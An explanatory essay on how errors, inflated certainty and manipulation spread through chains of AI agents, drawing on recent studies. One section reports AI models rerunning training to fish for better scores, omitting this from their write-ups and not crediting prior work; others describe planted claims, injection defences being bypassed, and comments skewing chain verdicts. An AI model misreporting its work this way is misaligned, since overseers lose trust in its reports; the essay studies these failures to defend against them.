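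The scores are log-odds, the logarithms of the odds of an error, so they can be added. Suppose a receiver's own score is −2, a 12 percent chance of error, and the adjustment is −0.5 if the sender was right and +2 if it was wrong. If the sender's risk of error is 20 percent, the adjustments average to zero and the receiver's risk stays at 12 percent. If the sender's risk is 60 percent, the average adjustment is +1 and the receiver's risk rises to 27 percent.

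Ganguly and colleagues tried this on systems of four agents. They arranged the agents in a line, had every agent read all earlier messages, or had several specialists report to a summarizer. The agents ran on small Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and answered school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and general questions from the web. The researchers scored the estimator by *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On the mathematics and medical questions, the estimator beat a version that saw only the receiver's side in 46 of 54 comparisons, by about 0.05 on average. In the line of agents, carrying the risk forward raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655.

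These gains are modest, and the scores vary widely. The medical scores were about 0.52, hardly better than chance, with the smallest model in a line, while the mathematics scores reached 0.89 with the largest model and a summarizer. The contamination method scored higher in some comparisons, including one by 0.06 with the largest model in a line.

A high AUROC shows that the estimator ranks answers well, but it doesn't give the developer a and b, because a ranking can be good even if every estimated risk is twice what it should be. Ganguly and colleagues also tested whether the two adjustments had their intended meaning, by giving the estimator true labels for which senders had been right and then giving it the opposite labels. The true labels should have worked better. They did in the line of agents, by 0.27, but they did slightly worse than the false labels when every agent read everything,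 and worse by 0.28 with the summarizer. Training the adjustments directly on the true labels fixed this in all three arrangements but left the quality of the predictions almost unchanged. So an estimator can be useful for choosing which answers to check without having learned how the receiver treats right and wrong senders, which is better measured by counting.

### Passing one text along many times

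Most experiments on longer chains copy the children's game of telephone, with each model's output becoming the next one's input. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human texts through chains of 50 steps, asking the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. Texts that started out different often moved towards the same state, which the researchers call an attractor. The pull was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

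Perez and colleagues didn't check facts, and their models are now old, but their result is relevant to the kind of errors a failed link introduces. If rewriting pulls texts in a consistent direction, some wrong answers will be more likely than others, and two chains that start from different papers may end up with similar mistakes.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) checked whether facts survived repeated translation. A model translated each English passage into another language and back 100 times. The passages were 100 to 200 words long, with 150 from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news). Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then broke the resulting text into single statements and checked each against the original, giving a score between 0 and 1.

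In the original text of one example, which used Thai as the second language, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds, "worth up to £50,000" could describe either the car or the damage to it. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000. After a hundred, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation because a large rock hit it and caused an explosion. The number 50,000 appeared in every round, but its currency and meaning changed. The scorer therefore has to check the whole claim, because a developer who only searched the last version for "50,000" would have marked the fact as correct.

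For a single model, the choice of language made more difference than anything else Mohamed and colleagues report. On the news texts, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 0.004 points per round through French and 0.018 through Thai. Mistral-7B lost 0.007 and 0.038. These averages are useful for comparing conditions, but the rate of loss can't have been constant, because at 0.038 a round, a perfect score would reach zero by the 27th of the 100 rounds. When the two models took random turns, the chain through Thai did better than Mistral alone and worse than Llama alone. The chain through French did no better than either model alone. Mixing models therefore didn't automatically correct the losses, which is expected if neither model has access to the original.

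Instructions can change such results considerably. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a review of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, includes a rerun of a telephone game with 15 agents. The original prompt included an instruction to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". The rerun compared that prompt with one that didn't mention accuracy and one with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. Without the request for accuracy, the messages drifted from the original message significantly faster.

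The paper also reports no statistical difference between the neutral prompt and the one asking for inaccuracy, but this is weak evidence that the two are the same. The estimated difference between them was 0.044, four times the 0.011 between the neutral and accurate prompts, but it was much less precise and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The score also measures how similar two messages are in overall meaning, so it treats a message that gives a figure of 81 percent as very similar to one that gives 18 percent.

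*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the request for accuracy as a flaw, because the original game was meant to show how information changes as people pass it on, and nobody tells people to be accurate. A developer wants to prevent those changes and should ask for accuracy if it helps, but the test must then use the same prompts as the working system. A summarizer that scored well when its prompt asked for accuracy may do worse when its prompt only asks it to be brief. Mohamed and colleagues also found that restrictive prompts, and settings that make the model's choice of words less random, reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

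### Twenty edits to the same document

Agents also pass along documents they have changed, such as a ledger or a piece of code. Testing the accuracy of these changes is awkward because someone has to know what the correctly edited document would look like. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, solve this by giving every edit an inverse. For example, a model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, it gets back the document it started with.

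The DELEGATE-52 benchmark has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including crystallography, genealogy and music notation. Each set comes with five to ten pairs of edits and some related documents that the model doesn't need. Nineteen models each went through ten pairs, or 20 interactions. Each interaction was a new session that started with the documents left by the previous one, so the procedure resembles a chain of 20 links that all run on the same model. A separate program for each field then compared the result with the original. For example, the ingredients and the steps of a recipe each count for 40 percent of the score and the tips for 20 percent, and writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score.

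The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, finished with scores of 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5, an average loss of about 25 percent. Across all 19 models, the average loss was about 50 percent. Losses varied greatly by field. Seventeen models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but got it wrong. A wrong entry can be worse for the recipient than a missing one. Someone who knows that a ledger had 200 entries can detect a missing entry by counting, but counting won't reveal a changed amount.

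Longer documents lost more. GPT 5.4 finished with 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded documents raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving it tools to read and write files and run code lowered the score to 68.3, though Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up and say a better one might help.

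### How the losses compare with constant decay

If a model loses the same share of the document in every round trip, its score after the first one is enough to predict the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 after two interactions, and 0.968 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.72. Its actual score after 20 interactions was 80.9. The prediction is too low for all 19 models, often by much more:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 |
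|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 0.04 | 14.7 |

Constant decay works well for Gemini 3.1 Pro over the first 12 interactions, predicting a score of 82 when the actual score was 84. After that the losses nearly stop, and the score falls by only 0.3 points between the 16th and 20th interactions.

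Part of the reason may be that the edits repeat. Most document sets have fewer than ten pairs, so later round trips reuse earlier edits. If an edit has already garbled a column, repeating it can't lose the same information again. Models still make new errors on repeated edits. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 kept getting worse, though more slowly, and ended at 58.7.

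Differences between documents probably matter as well. If four documents in five survive every round trip unchanged and the fifth loses 16 percent of its remaining content each time, the average score after one round trip is 96.8, the same as Gemini's. The average then falls more slowly, reaching 83.5 after ten round trips, because the documents that lose content soon have little left.

The pattern of large errors fits this explanation. Laban and colleagues count a round trip as a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points, and such failures account for about 80 percent of the damage. In the first round trip, 6.5 percent of Gemini's runs had a critical failure. If every later round trip carried the same risk, 49 percent of the runs would have had at least one by the end, but only 38 percent did. For Claude 4.6 Opus, the same calculation gives 77 percent, but the actual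 figure was 50 percent. So some documents appear to be much safer than others. When the average loss is 25 percent, many documents are almost intact and some are badly damaged, so a typical document isn't a quarter wrong.

The engineer has only one document, so the average is a poor guide unless she knows what kind of document hers is. A developer can help by reporting results separately for each kind and by testing at the length the chain will have. Short tests here exaggerated the long-run loss and didn't show the later differences between models. GPT 5 was slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5 after two interactions but almost 16 points behind after 20.

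The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT 5.4, dates from March 2026, and companies have since released stronger ones. Scores had been rising quickly, from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. The best current models probably lose less than 25 percent, though the exact loss will depend on the documents. The benchmark is public, so a developer can run it on the model the chain uses.

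### Why a well-preserved document can still mislead

Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the study as an examination of how well models preserve information. The scores therefore don't measure whether the information is true. If the original ledger contains a wrong amount, a model gets full marks for keeping it and loses some for correcting it. A summary of the coating paper would get a very low similarity score even if every sentence in it were true, because it leaves out most of the paper. Conversely, a long report could keep 99 percent of its content but lose its only mention that the trial used fresh water.

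The round trip can also hide errors. If one session converts a ledger into euros at the wrong exchange rate and writes the rate at the top of the file, the next session can use that rate to recover the original amounts. The score is perfect, but anyone who used the euro ledger would have had the wrong figures. In a real chain, the recipient usually sees the converted document, not the restored one.

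So a DELEGATE-52 score can't be used as f in a calculation about a particular claim. It is more useful for comparing models and for finding what makes their work worse, such as length or irrelevant material. Building even a measure of preservation took Laban and colleagues considerable effort. General-purpose methods, including asking GPT 5.4 to judge how alike two documents were, explained at most a quarter of the variation in DELEGATE-52 scores. A developer who measures a chain by asking a model whether the last message resembles the first will probably miss a lot. Ten specific facts per paper are easier to score and closer to what the engineer wants to know.

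### When the first report is already wrong

All these tests start from a text and measure how much of it survives. If the first system in a chain is reporting its own work, such as an experiment it ran, it also has to describe that work correctly, and later systems usually have nothing to check the description against.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new method for post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a language model after its initial training. Owen and Bye compared the results with SDPO, a method developed by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's method achieved none.

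Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Both models described their methods at length, although the methods did little, and barely credited the existing work they had used.

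Repeating a run and reporting the best result inflates the score because results vary by chance. If identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average with no real improvement. A reader who sees only the best score can't tell this from progress, but Owen and Bye could because they had the transcripts. They point out that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", since the problem was mostly what the write-ups left out.

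Suppose Fable 5's write-up had gone through a summarizer and an orchestrator, each with perfect fidelity. A test comparing each message with the one before it would have found no errors, yet the recipient would still have believed in an improvement that didn't exist. Relays may also introduce fewer errors than the originator. If an originator misdescribes its work one time in five, and three relays each have a fidelity of 0.95, the chain delivers an accurate account 69 percent of the time. Perfect relays would raise that to 80 percent, while a perfect originator would raise it to 86 percent.

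A developer can check the number of training runs in the write-up against the log of the program that ran the agent. It helps to plant failures as well as facts. The developer could give the subagent a coating paper with the results table removed, or a set of software tests that can't pass, and count how often it reports the problem. To judge how much to trust a reported success, the orchestrator needs to know what share of failed jobs the subagent reports as successes.

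Owen and Bye studied only a few models on one very hard project, and they don't know how much of the models' behavior was cheating and how much was confusion. Their results can't show how often a subagent misreports a task as simple as reading a paper. The results suggest that a newer model isn't necessarily more candid. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably learned about SDPO in training, scored higher than the other two by partly reimplementing it, and didn't mention that its method came from existing work.

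*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, notes that most tests of AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. The recipient of a report on such a task can often check the result without trusting the originator. But an orchestrator can't rerun a six-month corrosion trial, or 3,000 hours of training, each time it receives a report.

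## Writing a report that the next model can weigh

An orchestrator that can't rerun the corrosion trial has to judge the result from the message it receives. Suppose the message is "The coating reduces corrosion by 18 percent." The figure is right, but the paper called the result preliminary, and the orchestrator can't tell that from the message.

### How a summary makes a claim stronger

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models make a claim sound more certain when they reword it. They had five models paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged which version sounded more certain. One radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for the extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease without qualification.

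The models changed the level of certainty in 38 to 64 percent of their paraphrases of scientific findings, and in up to 75 percent of newspaper-style rewrites. Most of them raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models also changed the level of certainty. In newspaper-style rewrites, Claude Opus 4.7 changed it 56 percent of the time and raised it 32 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 changed it 46 percent of the time but raised it only 15 percent of the time. The rates depend on the judge, and the volunteers who checked its ratings often disagreed about which text sounded more certain. Still, the judge matched their average opinion better than a typical volunteer did.

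Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. But for scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite, so the subagent that first takes notes on the coating paper may distort its findings more than any later model does.

Summaries also widen claims. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for summaries that turned a result about particular patients into a general statement, a past result into a present-tense fact, or a finding into a recommendation. One abstract concluded that certain weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young patients. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment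 option", although that conclusion didn't mention safety. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the prompt, while the Claude models never exceeded 20 percent. All of these models are now old. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that one cause may be that models read general statements more broadly than their writers intended. If so, a model that reads "the coating reduces corrosion" may assume this is true in sea water too.

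Telling a model to be careful doesn't reliably help. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, DeepSeek's rate rose from 26 to 67 percent, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Belem and colleagues had more success telling models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty. The share of paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 51 to 40 percent, and increases became about as common as decreases. That removes the bias on average, but the reader of a single summary still doesn't know whether its certainty went up or down.

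Giving the model a form to fill in may work better. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, models used templates with explicit definitions to extract evidence from papers on microbes and cancer. Omissions were more common than distortions, which were infrequent and came mostly from the smaller models.

### Confidence laundering

An agent's doubt can also disappear before anyone summarizes its output. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, imagine an agent choosing between three search queries. In one case, it gives the first query a probability of 95 percent. In another, it gives the three queries 36, 34 and 30 percent. It sends the first query both times, so the next component receives the same text whether the choice was firm or nearly a tie. The query looks finished and valid, and the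 next agent relies on it more than the first agent's uncertainty would justify, a problem Shi and colleagues call *confidence laundering*.

The same thing could happen with a poor scan of the coating paper. One subagent reads the figure clearly as 18, another can't tell whether it is 18 or 13, and both write "18 percent". The orchestrator can still estimate the risk of a misreading, perhaps by noticing that 18 percent is high for a coating. But its estimate will be the same in both cases, because the messages are identical.

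To find out what would preserve the difference, Shi and colleagues used Qwen-1.5B, a small model, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several sources. The model searched the web and answered each question 20 times, and the researchers grouped the answers by meaning. If most answers fell into one group, they counted the model as certain about that question. If the answers were widely spread, they counted it as uncertain. They then tested how well a predictor could tell certain from uncertain cases using only what was in the handoff:

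| What the handoff contained | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Answer and a signal from the model's hidden state | 0.874 | 0.893 |

The *hidden state* is the set of numbers a model computes internally while producing its answer. The ranking is clear, but the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Among the 600 questions for which Shi and colleagues report the spread of answers, the model was uncertain about 79 percent. If the same cut-off applied here, always answering "uncertain" would have been as accurate as the predictor with the written description. The AUROC figures don't have this problem, because always giving the same answer would score 0.5.

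The experiment also measured whether the predictor could detect unstable answers, which aren't necessarily wrong. A model that misreads a table the same way 20 times would count as certain. In a separate comparison, closer to what a developer wants to know, Shi and colleagues found that several models were less overconfident about what they received when it came with an uncertainty signal.

### Whether to pass on the model's internal state

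Shi and colleagues argue for passing on some of the hidden state because a score shows that an answer is risky but not why, so the next agent can't tell whether to search again, ask the user or look for a better source. A written explanation can give the reason, but it includes only some of the model's doubts and depends on how the model phrases them. The hidden state may also hold traces of rejected alternatives and conflicting evidence. A developer could convert it into a few vectors and add them to the next model's input, or transfer part of it directly.

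This requires access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a model from another company usually doesn't have. The two models must also be compatible, and many chains mix models from different companies. People also can't read the result, so if the engineer recoated the plant and the coating failed, she couldn't use a list of vectors to find out what the subagent had doubted. Shi and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks and recommend adding a readable summary when people need to inspect the handoff.

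For most chains, a written description seems better than the hidden state. In the experiment it provided about two thirds of the hidden state's gain in AUROC over the answer alone, and any model can read it. A developer who can run the subagent repeatedly could also report the results directly. "In 14 of 20 runs, the subagent read the figure as 18" is easy to understand, and it states how often the subagent gave that reading, which the hidden state only helped to predict.

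### What to put in the message

A conclusion on its own, such as "the coating reduces corrosion", is quick to send and lets the recipient act at once. But the recipient can judge the conclusion only by the sender's past record and whether it sounds plausible.

A confidence figure lets the recipient set a threshold, for instance by opening the paper whenever the subagent is less than 90 percent sure. But "85 percent confident" is ambiguous unless the subagent states which claim it applies to. In the earlier calculation, the engineer could be 86 percent sure that the paper's figure was 18 percent but only 59 percent sure that the coating cut corrosion by a tenth or more. If the subagent gives the first number and the orchestrator takes it for the second, the orchestrator will be too confident in the coating. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also reports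 that the confidence models express in words is often miscalibrated and doesn't reliably match their internal confidence. A developer can check calibration by counting how many of the claims marked "90 percent" turn out to be right.

Including reasons in a report helps the recipient spot reasoning that doesn't apply to its situation. If a subagent explains that a coating works because 40 coated samples corroded less in fresh water, an orchestrator that knows the coating is for a plant by the sea can see that the result may not hold there. But a model can write plausible reasons for a figure it guessed, and reasons can make a false claim more persuasive than the claim alone.

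Quoting a source preserves any hedges in the quoted passage, and a program can check whether the quoted words appear in the source. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard record for quoted evidence, with the source's address, the exact excerpt and the time the agent retrieved it. A digital fingerprint of the source shows whether it has changed since. Checking the quoted words catches invented quotations, but not a genuine one that leaves out a caveat in the next sentence. The subagent could quote the row with the 18 percent figure exactly and never mention that the authors call the figure preliminary.

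A link to the source lets the recipient find what the sender left out, if it opens the link. An unopened link can give false confidence, since its presence doesn't show that the source supports the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes between having a citation, citing a relevant source and citing one that supports the claim. It also lists contradicted claims and omitted evidence as separate cases. The coating paper, for example, would be relevant to a claim about sea water but wouldn't support it.

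Linking to the sender's full notes also helps, because a sender may not realize which details matter. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this in 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. Eight agents each played once and left a 300-character note for the next. They learned less than a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything. Asking the writers for evidence, or for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, barely helped. But when each writer could read the full record of all the earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70 and 82 percent of the loss for the two strongest models in the worlds where that loss was largest. So a summarizer should work from the subagent's notes, and preferably the paper too, instead of condensing the previous summary.

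### Marking each claim as observed, inferred or told

A handoff should also label each claim as "observed" if the sender saw it directly, "inferred" if the sender worked it out, or "told" if the sender is relying on someone else's word. According to Kadaboina, two protocols for agent systems, A2A for communication between agents and MCP for connecting them to tools, have no field for such labels. *Pramāṇa* would add one with four types, based on classical Indian theories of knowledge: measurement, inference, analogy and citation. The three labels above are simpler and seem sufficient for the coating chain.

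Labels need to name who made each observation, because the next agent in the chain only receives a report of it. Here, the subagent read a sentence in the paper about pipes that the researchers had observed. If the summarizer copies "observed: 18 percent less metal lost", the orchestrator may think that an agent in the chain watched the trial. "The subagent observed that the paper reports 18 percent less metal lost" stays true however many models repeat it.

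Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, provide good evidence that a label can preserve a judgement that would be lost in prose. They invented 100 claims, such as the founding date of an imaginary town, and wrote several web pages for each, all depending on a single weak source. When they asked GPT-4o about the sourcing, it correctly marked 97 of the claims as weak. It then wrote a briefing on each claim. From the briefings alone, without seeing the pages, it called 76 of the claims established. When each briefing also included GPT-4o's own label, it called only 3 established.

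With correct labels from Claude Opus, four older OpenAI models called none of the weak claims established and accepted all 384 of the well-sourced ones they saw. A fixed English sentence worked as well as a computer-readable record. A briefing that explained each claim's support in free prose also kept the models from accepting weak claims, but its unnecessary qualifications made them too doubtful, and they accepted only 344 of the 384 well-sourced ones.

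The models also followed wrong labels in 159 of 164 cases, so a careless labeller can do a lot of harm. GPT-4o-mini called 41 of 60 relayed reports first-hand even when given an explicit list of who had told whom. Where possible, the program that runs the agents should decide the label. For example, it could reject "observed" unless its log shows that the subagent opened the page.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted through five steps, each run by a small model. When each step received only the previous one's text, 63 percent of the claims kept their meaning if the same model ran every step, and 31 percent if a different model ran each. When every claim also carried a record of its support status, source, evidence and history, the figures rose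 to 97 and 96 percent. Adding the record changed several things at once, including giving the claim its own field to copy, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. One model in the mixed-model chain returned the complete record only 65 percent of the time, which is a good reason to have a program carry the record alongside the text instead of having models rewrite it.

*The Civilization Framework* (2026) would add an instruction to treat every incoming claim as a hypothesis to test. This is sensible, but the instruction is the same for every claim, so it doesn't help the recipient decide which ones to test first. To decide that, the recipient needs to know each claim's source, whether anyone has verified it, and its confidence grade, which the framework also includes.

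### The coating summary, rewritten

Developers often don't ask agents to report their doubts. In *RECAP*, a 2026 paper on training agents to condense their own context, the prompt covers progress, decisions, constraints, observations, next steps and important data, and includes an instruction to be concise. It doesn't specifically cover what the writer was unsure about. *RobotUse* (2026) describes a more useful format, in which a subagent reports the outcome, the reason for it, any revisions and any unresolved issues.

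With a prompt that asks only for key findings, the summarizer might send the orchestrator this:

> The coating reduces pipe corrosion by 18 percent and is a promising option for the plant.

A better version would be:

> - Reported in the paper: over six months, coated pipe lost 18 percent less metal to corrosion than bare pipe. The trial used 40 samples, all in fresh water, and the paper calls the result preliminary.
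> - Observed by the subagent: page 7 of the paper reads "mass loss was 18% lower in coated specimens". According to a notice from the journal, the laboratory is re-examining its scales.
> - Inferred by the subagent: the result may not hold in sea water, because the paper reports no tests there. The task did not specify what kind of water the plant uses.
> - Not checked: whether the journal has retracted the paper, and whether anyone has repeated the trial.
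> - Sources: links to the paper, the notice and the subagent's full notes.

The new version keeps the journal's notice, which is an undercutting defeater, and the orchestrator can follow the link to find out whether the laboratory has finished its check. It also keeps "fresh water", which the first version replaced with "a promising option for the plant", an inference that it didn't label as one.

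The list of things not checked tells the orchestrator that nobody has looked for a retraction, so it can look for itself.

When the orchestrator calculates that the coating would pay for itself in six years, it should report that as its own inference and state its assumption that the 18 percent reduction would hold in the plant's pipes. If the journal corrects the 18 percent figure, or the plant tests pipe in sea water and gets a different one, the engineer will know that the six-year estimate has to change too.

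The new summary is much longer, which matters if the orchestrator has thirty coatings to read about. The developer could keep full entries only for claims that affect the decision and let the summarizer shorten everything else. A subagent that never opened the paper could still fill in every line of this form, but it would have to invent the quotation from page 7, and a program can check whether those words are on that page.

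## Allowing for a sender or source that manipulates

A subagent that can't open the coating paper may write down a wrong figure, but it gains nothing by making the coating look good. The coating's manufacturer would gain, and it could plant a false claim on a page the subagent will read or run its own agent to send a false report. A discount estimated from honest mistakes can fail badly here, because a manipulator chooses what to falsify.

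### Why an average error rate doesn't limit the harm

Suppose the plant bases 1,000 decisions on reports from AI systems. A wrong report costs $1,000 in 990 of them and $1 million in the other ten. If 1 percent of the reports are wrong at random, the expected loss is about $110,000. If a manipulator instead falsifies only the ten reports where an error costs $1 million, the reports are still 99 percent accurate, but the plant loses $10 million.

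The same problem affects confidence in a single report. Suppose the engineer initially thinks a new coating has a 30 percent chance of working. Manipulators have interfered with one report in a hundred, always to make the product look good, and all other reports are accurate. If she used that average rate, a favourable report would make her 98 percent confident that the coating works. But if the coating is expensive, and manipulators have interfered with half of the reports on expensive coatings, she should be only 46 percent confident. She can't learn this from a spot check of all the system's reports.

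Precise figures are also weaker evidence than they were when links failed only by accident, because a manipulator can include them on purpose.

Manipulators can also adapt to any discount or check they know about. If the orchestrator halves every figure that comes from a manufacturer, the manufacturer can double its figures. If it opens the original paper whenever a reported reduction exceeds 25 percent, a manipulator can claim 24 percent. Defences that do well in ordinary tests may therefore fail against someone trying to beat them. Developers often train models to ignore instructions planted in documents, or add filters to catch them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues got past a combination of two such defences every time, and past 12 others about as easily.

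### What manipulators do to the reasons for trust

For an anti-reductionist, evidence that people manipulate reports of a certain kind is an undercutting defeater, so a recipient who can't answer it loses the default right to believe those reports. Jonathan Adler's older article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers default trust in settings where speakers have little or no motive to deceive, such as when someone asks for the time or directions. People have more motive to deceive in a report on whether to buy a product.

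The mere possibility of manipulation can't defeat the default, or nobody could ever use it. A recipient can ask who would gain from a false report and whether they could have changed anything the chain read. The manufacturer would gain from a false report about its coating. It probably can't alter the journal's copy of the paper, but it could easily post on a forum about pipes.

Paul Faulkner thinks hearers have no default right to believe what they are told. According to a review of his book *Knowledge on Trust* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that hearers want the truth while speakers want to influence hearers, so speakers may lie as often as they tell the truth. This describes someone writing a sales page better than a subagent, which may have no stake in what the orchestrator believes. Faulkner's solution is that a hearer's trust can motivate the speaker to be honest. *Testimony,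 Trust, and Social Norms* replies that the speaker's trustworthiness solves the problem, not the hearer's trust. This reply seems clearly right for web pages, because a page's author never learns that a subagent trusted it.

Manipulation can also undermine a reductionist's evidence. Fricker thinks hearers can confirm that a particular speaker is trustworthy, but this is harder when the speaker may be behaving well to gain trust. An agent that has summarized a hundred papers accurately might lie about the next one because that one matters.

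An honest subagent's record can also be misleading. If the developer tested the subagent on papers nobody had tampered with, the record shows only how well it reads such papers. A subagent that reported a paper's contents perfectly would still pass on whatever the manufacturer had planted there. The developer can add manipulated papers to the test, but the results will apply only to the kinds of manipulation the developer thought of.

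### Ten comments in a chain of three models

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, measured how much of a manipulation reaches the end of a chain. They used 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 recall campaigns, in which voters decided whether to remove 31 legislators and a mayor from office. For each case, a model gave a verdict on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support for the recall. It passed its verdict, its confidence and a short reason to a second model, which did the same for a third. The researchers converted the verdicts to a scale from −1 to +1, so one step on the original scale equals a third of a point.

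Every model read the same official evidence, which consisted of background from Wikipedia and 7,108 posts from the officials' Facebook pages. In the manipulated chains, the first model also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of which took the same side. The chains used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six orders, and three more chains each used a single model.

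Nobody can say which verdict on a recall is correct, so Hsu and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. They compared each chain with a matching one in which no model saw the comments:

| Model's place in the chain | Shift from comments for recall | Shift from comments against recall |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.171 | −0.066 |
| Second | +0.105 | −0.058 |
| Third | +0.078 | −0.047 |

A shift of 0.171 is about half a step on the seven-point scale. It moved the first model's average verdict from −0.18, mildly against recall, almost to neutral. By the third model the shift was 54 percent smaller, but still too large to plausibly be due to chance. The comments against recall had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant for the first model. Hsu and colleagues selected the two sets of comments differently, so the weaker effect doesn't show that models are easier to push in one direction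 than the other.

The comments' influence on the chain depended heavily on which model read them. Claude's verdicts shifted by 0.28, enough to change its average from opposing recall to supporting it. GPT-4.1's shifted by 0.17. Gemini's shifted by 0.07, which wasn't significant on its own. The order of the models made no detectable difference. All three models are now old, so the ranking won't help much in choosing a model today.

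The manipulation had a smaller effect with fifty comments than with ten. Tone mattered more than the number of comments, since the ten most extreme comments shifted verdicts by 0.205 and the ten mildest by 0.104. So a recipient can't judge the risk from how much untrusted text the chain has read.

The later verdicts shifted by 0.032 more when all three models read the comments than when only the first model did. Keeping the comments from the later models therefore helped, but about three quarters of the influence still reached them through the first model's message.

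### Why the influence shrank

The influence faded because the later models had the official evidence and moved back towards their own reading of it, not because models garbled the message. Hsu and colleagues measured that reading by also asking each model for a verdict from the official evidence alone. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the verdict a model received differed from its own. The model moved off the received verdict in 42 percent of those cases and returned exactly to its own in 22 percent. On average, it went 24 percent of the way back, and the correction was larger when the two verdicts were further apart.

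Hsu and colleagues call this partial re-anchoring. They acknowledge that the models may instead have been moving towards a general default, such as a tendency to oppose recalls. The prompt also encouraged corrections by describing the earlier verdict as "for reference only" and instructing the model to form its own judgement from the evidence. Models in a chain without that instruction might correct less.

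When a verdict differed from their own, models adopted it 76 percent of the time if it came from a copy of themselves and 53 percent of the time if it came from another model. This suggests that a second copy of a model is a weaker reviewer than a different model. But later verdicts didn't shift significantly more in single-model chains than in mixed chains (0.116 against 0.079), though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

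The engineer's chain would probably correct less than these did. Its summarizer and orchestrator don't have the coating paper, so they can't return to their own reading of it. Giving them the paper would help against a false forum post, but not if someone had altered the paper itself.

### What carried the influence

The first model influenced the later models mostly through its reasons. When it passed on only its verdict and confidence, the later models ended up 0.021 away from their own verdicts on the official evidence. The difference was 0.097 when it also gave its reasons, and 0.067 when it gave its reasons without the numbers. The reasons could still state a conclusion in words, so the experiment doesn't show whether the arguments or the wording persuaded the later models.

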